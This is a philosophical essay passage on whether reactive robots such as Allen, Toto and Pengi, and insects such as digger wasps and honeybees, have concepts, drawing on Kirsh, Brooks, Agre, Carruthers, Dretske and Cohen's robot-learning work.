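The list shows that some tasks need more than perception more convincingly than it shows that they need concepts. Kirsh excludes a task from situation-determined activity if it requires knowledge that the agent must get by recall or reasoning. Tasks on the list therefore need something besides present perception, but a simple memory could be enough. A robot with a counter could put out one cup each time a guest came through the door. Kirsh also allows that a creature might be "pre-tuned to the future", so that it prepares for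 later needs without thinking about them. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn may be an example.

The third kind of activity is harder to manage that way. Suppose someone learns that a friend has broken his legs in a car accident. She will now expect to see him on crutches, which may help her recognize him from a distance. She was told about the accident in words, from no particular point of view, yet the news changed what she looks for. Kirsh thought this would be impossible to explain unless she had something like a long-term memory organized by objects, in which she could change what she expects of one of them.

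### Lunch and the refrigerator

Kirsh's household robot has to make its owner a midnight snack. In the simplest design, each of its wants works like the charge in a capacitor, building up over time and falling when the robot satisfies it. The robot acts on whichever want is strongest. Suppose it opens the refrigerator with hunger at 8 and thirst at 5, whether these are its owner's needs or its own. It picks the sandwich, and hunger drops to 2. Thirst is now the strongest want, so it picks the juice. The robot never has to decide in advance what to look for, because the contents of the refrigerator and the current strengths of its wants determine what it takes.

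This design goes wrong when one option is a better meal later. Kirsh imagined choosing between an unappetizing breakfast of "filboid sludge" and a chit for a five-course lunch at a restaurant called Panache. He would take the chit. A robot with a hunger level of 8 would take the sludge, because the chit would not reduce its hunger now.

A better design would weigh the options. Suppose the robot scores the breakfast at 3 and the lunch at 10, but counts the lunch at 80% because it comes later. The chit for the lunch then scores 8 and wins. But the robot can give the chit that score only if something inside the robot connects the slip of paper with a meal it cannot see. The robot may also have many considerations to weigh, such as taste, appearance, comfort and diet, which Kirsh mentions. He doubts that a designer could rank them in a fixed order, where a lower consideration matters only when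 the higher ones are tied. If hunger came first in such an order, a slightly more filling meal would always beat a much tastier one.

He called the alternative "desire management", which includes deliberating and weighing advantages against disadvantages. He argued that a system can reason about its desires, or combine them in new ways, only if it represents them separately. In his view, the representations must also be conceptual, because otherwise they would not be about lasting states of the world that the system can consider before they occur. A robot with only a few desires might manage without any of this, so his claim applies as the number of desires grows.

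A learning rule could produce the right choice without anything in the robot that stands for lunch. If good lunches have regularly followed chits, the rule can raise the value of chits until the robot picks one over a bowl of sludge. But suppose the restaurant, Panache, closes when the chit's learned value is 8 and the sludge's is 3. If each disappointment halves the chit's value, it falls to 4 and then to 2, so the robot takes two worthless chits before it switches to the sludge. Someone who knows what the chit is for would lose interest in it as soon as they heard that Panache had closed.

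The two ways of adjusting revise goals differently. The learning rule changes a weight, while the person gives up the subgoal of keeping the chit because it no longer serves anything else she wants. Neither adjustment produces a new final goal. Kirsh's example doesn't require one, since he describes relieving hunger as his top-level goal throughout and says that the complexity lies in choosing subgoals.

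Even dropping the subgoal at once may not require a concept. An engineer could store a link from the chit to the restaurant and another from the restaurant to lunch, and program the robot to delete the second when it receives the message "Panache closed". This would fail if the robot instead received news the engineer had not foreseen, such as that the street had flooded or the chef was ill. To see that this news also makes the chit worthless, the robot would have to combine what it knows about restaurants with what it knows about floods or illness. Concepts, as Kirsh defines them, would make a difference in this kind of case.

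### What to do when the usual repair fails

Kirsh's other requirement for a household robot is that it recover from failure. He compares it with a radio repairman who first tries the standard adjustments. If none of them works, the repairman reasons about what could be causing the fault to decide what to examine next. Because he knows why the standard adjustments usually work, he can also figure out why they might fail on this radio.

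A household robot would have the same trouble with a kettle that stays cold. The kettle could be broken or unplugged, or there could be a power cut. These look alike from where the robot stands but need different responses. Someone who understands what each possibility involves might listen for the refrigerator's hum, which a power cut would have silenced. A robot that falls back on a simpler behaviour whenever something fails has no reason to check the refrigerator.

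The designer could foresee the problem and build in a rule about the refrigerator, along with rules for many other faults. Suppose she considers ten appliances and ten kinds of fault. She can use what she knows about each appliance and each fault to work out what to do about all 100 combinations, and then install 100 separate rules. The robot will now do as well as she would in those cases. Kirsh acknowledged that such a machine could be produced systematically, but only by a designer "who used concepts and compiled his answer to hide the systematicity". Compiling here means turning a general understanding into fixed responses that work without it.

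Allen's designer did the same with OBSTACLE, and Kirsh's remark shows what the robot lacks as a result. When an eleventh appliance arrives, the designer can learn how it works and combine this with what she already knows about the ten faults. The robot needs ten more rules, and its first 100 do not help it find them because they contain the answers without the reasons.

### Adding more layers

Brooks thought that his approach could eventually account for all of human intelligence, partly because evolution took much longer to perfect perception and movement in a changing world than to add the abilities we usually think of as intelligent. He regarded perception and movement as a necessary basis for those abilities. The layering in his subsumption architecture, which he had used for Allen, was a crude analogy to this evolutionary sequence. On this view, Kirsh's household robot would be a can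 collector with many more layers, and nobody could tell in advance which of them would need concepts.

The best evidence for this was Toto, which could travel to places it could not currently sense. Maja Matarić built it in Brooks's laboratory. As Toto wandered around an office, a small part of its network became dedicated to each new landmark, such as a stretch of wall or a corridor, and formed links with the parts for neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto to a landmark, a higher layer activated the corresponding part. The activation spread along the links, adding up distances, and when it reached the part for Toto's current position, it gave the direction of the shortest route. Brooks concluded that such systems can have goals, make plans and form expectations without symbols or a central model.

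Toto therefore does one of the five things on Kirsh's list, since it acts on what lies beyond its sensors. But it handles competing goals much as the capacitor robot does. When several goals are active at once, Toto heads for the nearest, a rule that would lead a household robot to eat the breakfast.

Brooks had other ways of coordinating behaviours, including a scheme for switching groups of them on and off and a system modelled on lobster hormones, but he did not claim to have shown that they would be enough. He wrote that nobody could yet say the approach would extend to arbitrarily complex systems, and he thought it equally unfounded to say so of traditional AI. His robots had learned maps, calibrations and ways of coordinating existing behaviours, but not new behaviours. His group had tried once to produce new behaviours, by simulated evolution, and failed. Until a robot can learn new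 behaviours, someone else has to write its layer for coffee cups, and that person presumably has the concept of a coffee cup.

### Pengi and the bee it is attacking

Philip Agre and David Chapman, two other researchers at Brooks's laboratory, gave a second reply in *Pengi* (1987), which presented a program that played a video game without an explicit model of the game world. In the game, Pengo, the player controls a penguin among ice cubes and hostile bees. The penguin can kill a bee by kicking a cube into it, and bees can kick cubes at the penguin.

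Pengi keeps track of things by their role in what it is doing, whereas a conventional program would give every bee a name, such as BEE-34, and record where each one was. *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre, 1988) gives examples such as "the-bee-I-am-attacking" and "the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking". Agre called this deictic representation because what it refers to depends on the agent's situation, as with the words "this" and "here". If Pengi gives up on one bee and goes after another, the second becomes the-bee-I-am-attacking, so the same routine applies to it. The red-streak grasp did not carry over from cans to cups in this way.

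Pengi has no stored plan for its best trick, though the trick looks like a plan with two steps. When no cube is in line with a bee, Pengi looks for a cube that, if kicked, will slide into a second cube and stop in line with the bee. The penguin kicks the first cube, walks round behind it and kicks it again, this time at the bee. Pengi checks the screen continually, so once the cube has stopped, it finds a cube in line with a bee, which would be a good reason to kick the cube however it had got there. If a bee knocks the cube away in the meantime, Pengi does something else.

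Simple routines can also combine into longer patterns. In an example from the notes *Situated Activity*, one rule makes the player run away when something is chasing it, and another makes it kick through any wall it runs into. Together, these rules make the player run and kick repeatedly, although neither rule specifies repetition.

Pengi looks ahead by examining a screen that shows everything it needs. It can trace the path along which a cube would slide, but a household robot cannot see what tomorrow's lunch will require by looking in the refrigerator. Agre himself expected other activities to require memory or the ability to visualize things that were not present, and he thought a harder version of Pengo might sometimes require a plan in something like natural language.

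Agre also said that Pengi could compensate for small changes in the bees' strategy, but that large ones would require new representations, which it could not form. When people asked whether Pengi understood what it was doing, his short answer was no. He described the long hyphenated names as labels that he and Chapman had placed on Pengi's wires. The hyphens are appropriate because a wire labelled "the-bee-I-am-attacking-is-running-away-from-me" carries one signal for the whole condition. Pengi cannot apply the part about running away to something else unless the designers have provided a wire for that too.

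### A small circuit for a very large number of situations

Pengi's approach does weaken one of Kirsh's arguments. He reasoned that a robot without concepts would need a vast number of internal states to deal with all the ways things can go wrong. Matthew Ginsberg, an AI researcher, made a similar objection to designs that specify an action for every possible set of sensor readings. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of sensors, so 20 on-off sensors have 2²⁰ possible sets of readings, or just over a million.

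Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that this calculation applies to arbitrary rules, whereas real tasks have a structure that a designer can exploit. To demonstrate this, he wrote Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of lettered blocks, such as one that spells "fruitcake". Chapman showed it solving a problem with 45 blocks and 45! (about 10⁵⁶) possible configurations, using a circuit of only 152 logic gates to decide what to do.

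Blockhead manages this with a few visual markers, which work like fingers kept on places in the image. It puts one marker on the bottom block of the stack it has to copy and reads the block's letter. Then it finds another block with that letter, moves whatever is on top of it to the table, and adds the block to the new stack. It moves the first marker up one block and repeats this until the marker reaches empty space. Blockhead never records what the unwanted blocks are or where each one ends up, because this makes no difference to the task. It therefore doesn't distinguish between most of the 10⁵⁶ configurations.

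A huge number of possible situations therefore does not prove that a robot needs concepts. But Chapman himself recognized which differences between situations did not matter, and he built the circuit to ignore them. He accepted that the best criticisms of Pengi were that it was specific to one domain, did not improve with practice, and could not detect some kinds of novel situation. He regarded these as limits of the program rather than of the research, and hoped that work on acquiring new skills would remove them.

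People also simplify tasks through conventions for organizing their surroundings. Agre and Horswill (1997), in *Lifeworld Analysis*, included these conventions in their account of an agent's environment and studied how they reduce the computation an activity requires. If a family always keeps clean cups on the same shelf, its robot does not have to search for them. The robot then relies on the family to put the cups back, and would need new rules in a house where people left them in the dishwasher.

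### Information without concepts

The coffee cup example suggested that a robot could have fairly general information without concepts. Kirsh gave other examples from computer vision, where programs often compute edges, textures and changes in depth before they identify any objects. This information is explicit, but the system can use it only at that stage of visual processing. It cannot store an edge in long-term memory as a fact about a table, or wonder whether something else has the same edge. Such states are good candidates for nonconceptual content. If a robot has them, we can say it has information about the cup's shape without saying it thinks the cup has that shape.

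The philosopher Adrian Cussins used nonconceptual content to explain how concepts might develop from practical abilities. In *The Connectionist Construction of Concepts* (1990), he argued that a creature's information about a place can consist in its ability to find the way there. If it can do so from only one starting point, the information depends heavily on the creature's perspective. As it becomes able to reach the place from more starting points, the information depends less on perspective and comes closer to a concept of the place.

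Herbert and Toto would be at different points on this scale. Herbert's rules for returning home retrace a route. Toto can go from any landmark on its map to any other, so with ten connected landmarks it can make 90 different journeys. Combining starting points and destinations this freely resembles what the generality constraint requires. But Toto uses the map only to travel. Nothing in Brooks's description suggests that it could compare the lengths of two corridors or work out that a landmark was a poor place to leave a cup. Cussins's proposal makes it plausible that there are many stages between a reflex and a concept, and that a machine might stop at any of them.

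One can also argue that some tasks require representation without settling whether they require concepts. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio's *Doing without representing?* (1994) called such tasks "representation-hungry" and distinguished two kinds. One involves things that are absent, nonexistent or merely possible, such as the lunch at Panache. The other requires an agent to treat alike things that share no simple physical feature. A household robot would face this second kind if its owner told it not to touch the lodger's food, which might be a carton of milk, half a lemon and some leftover curry.

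In both cases no perceptible cue could guide the robot directly, so Clark and Toribio concluded that something inside it has to guide it instead. This claim is weaker than Kirsh's. A trained network could transform the robot's camera images so that all the lodger's food produced similar internal states, and this might count as a representation even if the robot could use it only to leave the food alone. That would not show that the robot had the concept of belonging to someone, which applies to an umbrella as well as to food.

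Some philosophers reject even the weaker claim. They argue that past experience may change a creature so that it behaves appropriately towards something absent, without an internal state that stands for it. The robot that has learned to value chits is a possible example. But after the restaurant closes, the robot changes its behaviour only once chits fail to bring the usual reward, so the objection works better for absent things that have not changed than for things that are merely possible.

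### Necessary, or only cheaper

Kirsh claims in his abstract that concepts are either necessary for certain kinds of perception, learning and control or make them computationally simpler. He gives good reasons to think they make these tasks simpler, but his case that they are necessary often depends on the lack of a known alternative. For example, he finds it "hard to see" how a creature could choose sensibly among complicated futures without concepts, and says of representations in learning that "we know of no other way" to make similarities easy to notice. These were fair reports of the research when he wrote the paper in 1987, but an alternative that nobody has thought of may still exist.

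More generally, behaviour on a fixed set of tasks cannot show that concepts are necessary. A designer could in principle take any finite list of situations, including what happened beforehand, and build a machine that looks up the right response to each. It would behave exactly like a machine that worked the responses out. For the 100 combinations of appliance and fault, concepts reduce the number of rules needed. But if ten considerations can each take ten values, a complete table has ten billion entries, too many to write by hand. Concepts might then be necessary in practice, unless someone finds a shortcut like Chapman's.

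The argument that concepts are necessary is stronger when the robot has to respond correctly to a new situation the first time, without preparation or advice. If the situation perceptibly resembles familiar ones in the right way, a broad nonconceptual skill may be enough, as it could be for an unfamiliar cup. If the resemblance is not perceptible, the robot has to work out the response by combining things it already knows in a new way. On Kirsh's account, this ability is a large part of having concepts. He does not require the machine to contain separate symbols, so any mechanism that could do this across a wide enough range of cases would qualify.

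This makes the necessity partly a matter of definition, but it also shows what evidence to look for. Suppose the owner tells the household robot for the first time that a guest is allergic to nuts. A robot with a rule against serving nuts will leave them off the plate. If it also washed the knife that had just been in the peanut butter, without having any rule about knives, that would be much better evidence that it had the concept of an allergy.

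## Honeybees and digger wasps under the same tests

A honeybee, with a brain of about a million neurons, finds its way across kilometres of countryside and learns which flowers are worth visiting. Kirsh thought that praying mantises have no concepts, and many people would say the same of all insects. If bees also fail the tests that Allen fails, then either bees navigate and learn in this way without concepts or the tests are too strict.

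### The wasp at her burrow

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it on the threshold. She goes inside, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote that if someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in again without it. He reported that one wasp did this forty times. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this sort of mindlessness, and Daniel Dennett used the story for some thirty years.

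Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the experiment to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre reported forty repetitions by one wasp, but he also reported that wasps in another colony of the same species dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test on an American *Sphex* over several days. The wasp took her grasshopper straight in after they had moved it four times, then four times again, then seven. Wooldridge's apparent source, a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, gives the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

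In 1985, Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test that Keijzer found. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to up to 15 positions around the burrow. Twelve repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the wasps had good reason to persist, because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. In a related genus, Walter Teschner found wasps that use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so they have to learn to turn somewhere else before they can skip it.

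So the popular story is wrong about how rigid these wasps are, but the wasps that broke the loop may not have understood anything the others did not. Suppose a wasp's tendency to inspect starts at 10 and drops by 1.5 with each visit, while her tendency to drag the prey straight in stays at 5. After four visits, her tendency to inspect has fallen to 4, so she drags the prey in. An engineer could give a robot the same rule in a few lines of code. Repetition doesn't prove that a concept is missing either, since people sometimes go back to check a locked door even though they know what a locked door is.

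Gerard Baerends's observations of digger wasps are more telling. He studied a species that tends several nests at once, and he used artificial plaster nests so that he could change their contents. The wasp visits a nest without prey, and the number of caterpillars she brings afterwards depends on how large the larva was and how much food it had left. The effect of one visit can last into the next day, whereas Herbert, the can-collecting robot, kept no information for longer than three seconds. The wasp retains information about a particular nest while she is somewhere else, though Baerends's experiments show her using it only to decide how much food to bring.

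### Matching colours, patterns and smells

The best-known evidence for concepts in insects comes from honeybees. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues reported that bees could learn the concepts SAME and DIFFERENT. Giurfa (2021) describes the method in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*. A bee flies into a Y-shaped maze and passes a sample at the entrance, such as a blue disc. She then chooses between two arms, one marked blue and the other yellow. For bees learning sameness, the arm that matches the sample contains sugar water. The sample varies between blue and yellow, and the sugar changes sides, so always choosing blue or always turning left does not work.

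After 60 training trials, the researchers gave the bees stimuli they had not met in the maze. Bees trained on colours saw vertical or horizontal black-and-white gratings, and bees trained on gratings saw colours. Both groups tended to choose whatever matched the sample. Bees that had learned to match smells also went on to match colours. Other bees learned the opposite rule, choosing the stimulus that differed from the sample, and applied it to new stimuli too. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) gives the average success rate in these experiments as around 75%, where guessing would give 50%.

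The transfer matters because a bee that had only learned to associate certain colours with sugar would have no basis for choosing when it saw gratings. Giurfa concludes that bees have an abstract representation of sameness. He adds that in later experiments bees matched displays by the number of items in them, succeeding with two or three items but beginning to fail at four.

This is more than the sorting test requires. A bee that matches a smell to a smell and then a colour to a colour is responding to something that no single colour or smell has. The bee also meets part of the generality constraint, because it applies one relation to several kinds of thing. The experiments don't show whether it can do anything with the relation apart from choosing an arm.

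### A network that notices repetition

Cope and colleagues showed that a fairly simple circuit could produce the same results. They modelled the mushroom bodies, a part of the insect brain involved in learning. Certain cells there respond up to 50% less to a stimulus when the bee encounters it again soon after the first time. In the model, the sample at the entrance weakens the response to the matching arm, so the strength of the signal distinguishes "same" from "different".

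The network can learn from this difference without information about what the stimuli are. Suppose a new stimulus gives a signal of 10 and a repeated one gives 7. An inhibitory neuron responds only to signals above 8, so only new stimuli set it off. Before training, it subtracts 5 from both the "go" signal and the "no-go" signal. A new stimulus then gives 5 for each and a repeated one gives 7 for each, so neither signal is stronger. In training for sameness, every wrong choice strengthens the neuron's effect on "go". Once it subtracts 8 there, a new stimulus gives 2 for "go" against 5 for "no-go", and the network tends to reject it and try the other arm. Training for difference weakens the effect. If the neuron subtracts only 2, a new stimulus gives 8 for "go" against 5 for "no-go", and the network tends to choose it.

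Because the neuron responds to the strength of the signal, the rule carries over to any new pair of stimuli. The full model learned at about the same rate as real bees and transferred what it had learned. When the researchers switched off learning in the inhibitory pathway, the transfer disappeared.

If bees work this way, their concept is closer to JUST ENCOUNTERED than to SAME. Someone with the concept SAME can tell that two coats are the same colour even when both have been hanging in front of her all morning, but this network could not, because both colours would give a weak signal. Cope and colleagues call it "a rather limited form of concept learning", and contrast bees with capuchin monkeys, whose matching does not depend on a short delay.

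Their model shows only that such a circuit would be enough. It also fits the timing badly, because the weakened response in the bee's brain lasts several minutes, while Giurfa reports that bees remember the sample for only about five seconds. Giurfa also takes a different view of what simple circuits prove. He thinks a small network that reproduces the bees' performance helps to explain how a small brain can support concepts. This is reasonable, since human concepts presumably depend on circuits too. But if having the concept SAME requires only transfer to new stimuli, then Cope's simulated bees have it too, and so would a robot running the same few equations.

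### Above and below, on film

Researchers have filmed how bees solve a task that tests another of their apparent concepts. In a 2011 experiment, Aurore Avarguès-Weber and colleagues gave bees a choice between two patterns, each with a black cross and one other shape. Some bees found sugar at the pattern with the shape above the cross, and others at the pattern with the shape below it. The bees learned which pattern to choose, and they still chose correctly when the cross appeared with a shape they had not seen in training. The researchers concluded that bees could learn the relations "above" and "below".

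Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018), in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, repeated the experiment with cameras recording 120 frames a second. They analysed 19 bees over 50 training trials each. Eleven bees learned the task by a fairly lenient standard, and those eleven made the correct first choice 63.6% of the time in the tests with a new shape.

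The films showed that the bees usually entered an arm by habit or at random, then flew up to the pattern. They inspected the lower shape first in 64.2% of cases, compared with the 33.3% expected if they had chosen at random among the lower shape, the upper shape and the feeder. They usually went next to a feeder, not the upper shape. A bee that has to find a shape above the cross can succeed this way by staying in the arm if the lower shape is the cross and leaving if it is anything else. A bee trained on "below" can use the reverse rule. Neither bee has to look at the upper shape or register how the two shapes are arranged.

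The test with a new shape could not have exposed this, because the cross was still there. A bee using the lower-shape rule and a bee with the concept ABOVE would both choose correctly, so a correct choice is not evidence for one over the other. The same problem arose with Allen's avoidance of walls, but there it was found by reading the program, while finding it in the bees took 46 hours of film.

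A different test could separate the two explanations. Suppose a bee trained on "below" has to choose between a disc below the cross and a disc below a diamond. A bee using the lower-shape rule should have no preference, because neither pattern has a cross at the bottom. A bee that had learned to look for something below the cross should prefer the first.

One of the 19 bees may have done something more sophisticated. In nine of its last ten visits, it chose the correct arm from the central chamber, before inspecting either pattern closely. Guiraud and colleagues thought this fitted concept learning, but the evidence is weak. If the bees chose at random, each would have about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, and there would be roughly an 18% chance that at least one of the 19 did so. Even if the bee could choose from a distance, it might have been looking at the lower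 shape from further away.

The bees do better on the error-detection test. Wrong feeders contained bitter quinine, and after tasting it the bees typically inspected the shapes and the feeder again several times before changing arms. The successful learners also got better at leaving a wrong arm before tasting anything. They did so on 19% of their entries into wrong arms over all of training, rising to 28% in the last ten trials, compared with 6% over all of training for the bees that failed to learn. This comes close to meeting Colin Allen's condition for having a concept, but the bees probably became better at detecting a cross in the lower position.

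Later studies give more reasons to examine how insects succeed. *Approach Direction Prior to Landing Explains Patterns of Colour Learning in Bees* (2021) cites an experiment in which honeybees were supposed to choose the display with more shapes, but relied on the time they spent scanning instead of the number. In *Relational reasoning in wild bumblebees revisited* (2023), bees could match an item by either appearance or position. They went by appearance when the options were far apart and showed no preference when the options were close together.

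By 2025, *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task* had tracked bumblebees every four milliseconds as they told a plus sign from a multiplication sign, which is much the same figure turned by 45 degrees. In its example flight path, the bee inspects the patterns one after another. Giurfa (2025), in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, still lists sameness, difference, above and below among the abstract rules that bees learn.

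The film of the above-and-below task shows that success in a transfer test is evidence that an animal has the concept only if the test has removed the simpler cues, and that researchers may not know what those cues are until they watch the animal closely. The film does not directly undermine the sameness experiments, because the bees in those experiments transferred to entirely new stimuli and had no familiar cross to look for.

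### How much recombination is enough

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that insects have concepts regardless of how these experiments turn out. He bases this on how bees forage. A bee learns where food is, flies home, and dances to show other bees its direction and distance. She may collect nectar from one place and water from another. Carruthers takes this to show that bees have beliefs and desires made of separable parts, such as a kind of resource, a direction and a distance.

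The obvious objection is Evans's generality constraint. In the strong form that *Invertebrate Minds* sets out, a creature must be able to think every possible combination of its concepts. A bee probably can't. It may never think about nectar except as something to collect, or wonder whether another bee is north of the hive. Carruthers (2012), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, replies that some versions of the constraint are badly motivated, and that the well-motivated ones support the case for invertebrates. On the weak version he defends, a creature that can think that *a* is F must also be able to combine *a* and F with *some* other concepts. A bee would satisfy this if it can represent nectar 200 metres to the north and could also represent water there or nectar to the south.

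Carruthers reasons that the constraint is supposed to follow from the idea that thoughts have parts, and that idea requires only that the parts can occur in some other thoughts, not all. The human habit of combining ideas for no practical purpose seems to him a further ability, which a creature could lack and still have concepts.

Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, argues that bees do not satisfy the generality constraint, and that Carruthers's account also fails to explain concept individuation, or what makes something one concept and not another. The second objection also applied to Allen, because its movements fitted several concepts equally well.

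Some evidence suggests that bees do not always build representations from parts. Giurfa describes experiments in which bees learn to respond to smell A mixed with B, and to C mixed with D, but not to A with C or B with D. Since each smell is rewarded equally often, the bees cannot succeed by adding up what they have learned about the single smells. On one influential theory, they treat each mixture as a new stimulus. They would then resemble the creature with a single response to red tomatoes. Carruthers can accept this result because it is not evidence about how bees represent the place where they found nectar.

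Elisabeth Camp, another philosopher, agrees with Carruthers that concepts do not require language and that recombination matters. In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), she adds that the thinker must be able to entertain many of the recombined thoughts when it is not directly confronted with what they are about. A creature without this ability could still have a perfectly systematic set of representations that its surroundings switched on and off, but Camp doubts that it would be thinking in the interesting sense. She treats the ability as a matter of degree, and regards an animal that works out how to reach a goal by means that are not in front of it as a good example.

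Bees partly meet Camp's demand. A bee that follows a dance in the dark hive receives information about a place it cannot see. *Learning of Abstract Concepts and Rules by the Honeybee* (Zhang 2006) reviews experiments in which bees learned that a horizontal grating at the start of a maze meant choosing a blue square at the next stage and a disc divided into sectors at the one after. When the researchers changed the order, a bee that met the sectored disc first still chose the blue square and the horizontal grating later. Seeing one item apparently made the bee recall the others while they were out of sight. But something in front of the bee prompted the recall each time, and the bee used what it recalled only to get through the maze.

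### What this means for reactive robots

If Carruthers's weak constraint were sufficient, Allen would have concepts, because it can register any combination of direction and distance in its sonar returns. That would be an odd result, but Carruthers does not have to accept it. He also requires beliefs and desires that interact to produce action, so that one belief can serve different desires. A bee can use the location of a flower patch to fly back there or to direct its dance. Allen uses the direction of an echo only in its sum of forces. Toto comes closer to meeting the requirement, since it can use a landmark on its map as either a destination or a starting point.

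On Camp's view, Allen fails more simply, because its forces represent only what its sensors are currently detecting. Toto partly meets her standard because it can plan a route to a corridor it cannot sense. So neither philosopher's standard rules out machines as such, and Toto would rank higher by Camp's than a bee that could only match a colour it had just seen.

Learning cannot be what gives a bee concepts, although it is the most obvious difference between a bee and Allen. Cope and colleagues mention an earlier network, designed for use in robots, that learned the matching task in three trials, whereas bees need about 60. A robot with this network would learn faster than a bee but might still be able to use sameness only to choose an arm of the maze. Learning does change where the categories come from, since nobody specified in advance what a bee should treat as alike.

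Flexibility is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on the kind. A wasp that stops inspecting after four attempts has varied her behaviour, but a fading tendency to inspect would explain this. One of Teschner's wasps, working on a steep slope, lost a caterpillar six times because it slid away while she turned round. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle, dragged it above the opening and braked it with her legs as she turned. If she did this because she had registered what was going wrong, she was using information about the slope in a way her usual routine did not provide for. However, a single observation cannot rule out that she varied her routine by luck.

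The bee therefore has a better claim to concepts than Allen mainly because it can use the same stored information for more than one purpose, and to some extent when the thing is out of sight. This is a difference of degree, and a robot could have more of this ability than Allen does. The bee's claim is strongest for places and food. For SAME and ABOVE, the experiments have mostly tested only one use, choosing where to land. We can read Allen's program and confirm that the robot draws no conclusions from an echo, but nobody can yet read a bee's brain in that way, so finding out whether bees can use sameness for anything else will take a different kind of experiment.

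## Robots that form their own categories

An engineer decided in advance what Allen should treat as alike, which nobody did for the honeybee. In the late 1990s, Paul Cohen's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts tried to build a robot that was more like the bee in this respect. *Learning Concepts by Interaction* (Cohen, 2000) explains the aim with the example of a robot that changes direction whenever a function named "obstacle-in-path" detects something. The robot often pushes obstacles aside but doesn't know that it can, and it traces a path whenever it moves but doesn't know what a path is. Cohen concluded that the concept of an obstacle belongs to the programmer, not the robot, and he wanted robots to "dream up such concepts for themselves".

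This suggests that a concept is a system's own if the system formed it. Forming a concept cannot be necessary for having it, since most people learned the concept PRIME NUMBER from a teacher. Whether forming a concept is sufficient for having it depends on what the system formed and how much of the work its designers did.

### Dretske on learning and wiring

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the American philosopher Fred Dretske gave a reason to think that learning makes a difference. He started from indication, as when the rings in a tree trunk indicate the tree's age. On his account, a state indicates a condition if, in the given surroundings, the state never occurs without that condition. Since indication in this sense cannot be wrong, he had to explain how a representation can be. He proposed that a state represents a condition if its function is to indicate that condition, and misrepresents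 when it fails to do so.

Learning can give a state such a function. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar, but only when a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain, C, indicates that the light is on. At first C has no effect on pressing. But because pressing brings food only when C is present, the connection between C and pressing grows stronger until C causes the rat to press. If some other state had indicated that the light was on, training would have connected that state to pressing instead. So C controls the pressing because of what it indicates, and indicating that the light is on has become its function. If a reflection later produces C while the light is off, C misrepresents the light as on.

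Dretske called the light coming on the triggering cause of a particular press. He called the training the structuring cause, because it explains why the rat's brain is arranged so that the light has this effect. Allen's avoidance has a structuring cause too, because an engineer connected the sonar to the motors knowing that echoes indicate obstacles. But the engineer made use of that fact, not Allen. On Dretske's view, an animal's inherited reflexes fall short for a similar reason. A moth may dive at the cry of a bat because moths with this wiring survived in the past, but nothing that has happened to this moth helped connect the cry with diving.

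Cohen, Oates and colleagues (2001), in *Robot Baby 2001*, agree with Dretske that a meaningful state must reliably indicate something and that the system must use it to guide action. They doubt that the state must also have got its function by learning, although they wanted their robots to learn so that engineers would not have to supply the meanings. Cohen and Litch (1999), in *What are contentful mental states?*, object that Dretske relies on a distinction between kinds of representation that nobody can maintain in practice when studying robots. The learning requirement also implies that a copy of a trained robot lacks the original's meanings. Philosophers usually discuss this difficulty through Donald Davidson's Swampman, an accidental duplicate of a person.

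Another problem is that the requirement is easy to meet. Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by supervised learning, which adjust their outputs to match given answers, satisfy Dretske's criteria for agency just as reinforcement learners do. For example, a network could learn from images labelled by people to stop a robot whenever its camera shows an obstacle. The network would have learned this response, but it would have been trained to reproduce those people's judgements. Dretske's argument gives a reason to say that a learned state means something to the system. It doesn't establish that this meaning is independent of the designer's, or that the state is a concept in any stronger sense than reliable sorting with the possibility of error.

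### How the Pioneer robot sorted its experiences

*Natural Semantics for a Mobile Robot* (Cohen and Beal, 1999) describes a robot that learned without labels. The robot, a Pioneer 1, had two driven wheels, a gripper, a simple camera system and seven sonar sensors. The researchers gave it short programs for actions such as moving, turning and opening the gripper, and a drive to do things it had not done recently or explore things it did not recognize. A computer recorded about 40 sensor values every 100 milliseconds, so five seconds of activity produced about 2,000 numbers.

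Cohen describes a four-second episode in which the robot drives past an object on its left. The object's patch of light drifts to the left and upwards in the camera image, and after about 1.8 seconds its recorded position jumps to the constant value that the system returns when nothing is in view. The readings change in roughly the same way whenever the robot passes something on its left, so a program that groups episodes with similar patterns of readings will put these together, even though it has no information about objects or passing.

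One of the laboratory's methods compared episodes by dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one series of readings in time until it fits another as closely as possible. For example, a robot's sonar might give 4, 3, 2, 1 as it drives quickly towards a wall, and 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 on a slower approach. Stretching the first series to twice its length makes the two identical, so the program counts them as the same kind of episode. After comparing every pair of episodes, the program merges the most similar ones into clusters until a stopping rule applies, then finds the most central member of each cluster, which the researchers called a prototype.

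A robot can use a prototype to make predictions. In *Continuous Categories For a Mobile Robot*, Rosenstein and Cohen (1999) used a related method and averaged the robot's readings from seven occasions when it bumped into a wall. The resulting prototype shows how the robot's speed, forward sonar and bump switch typically change over five seconds. When its latest readings match the start of this pattern, the robot can predict that the bump switch will soon go off.

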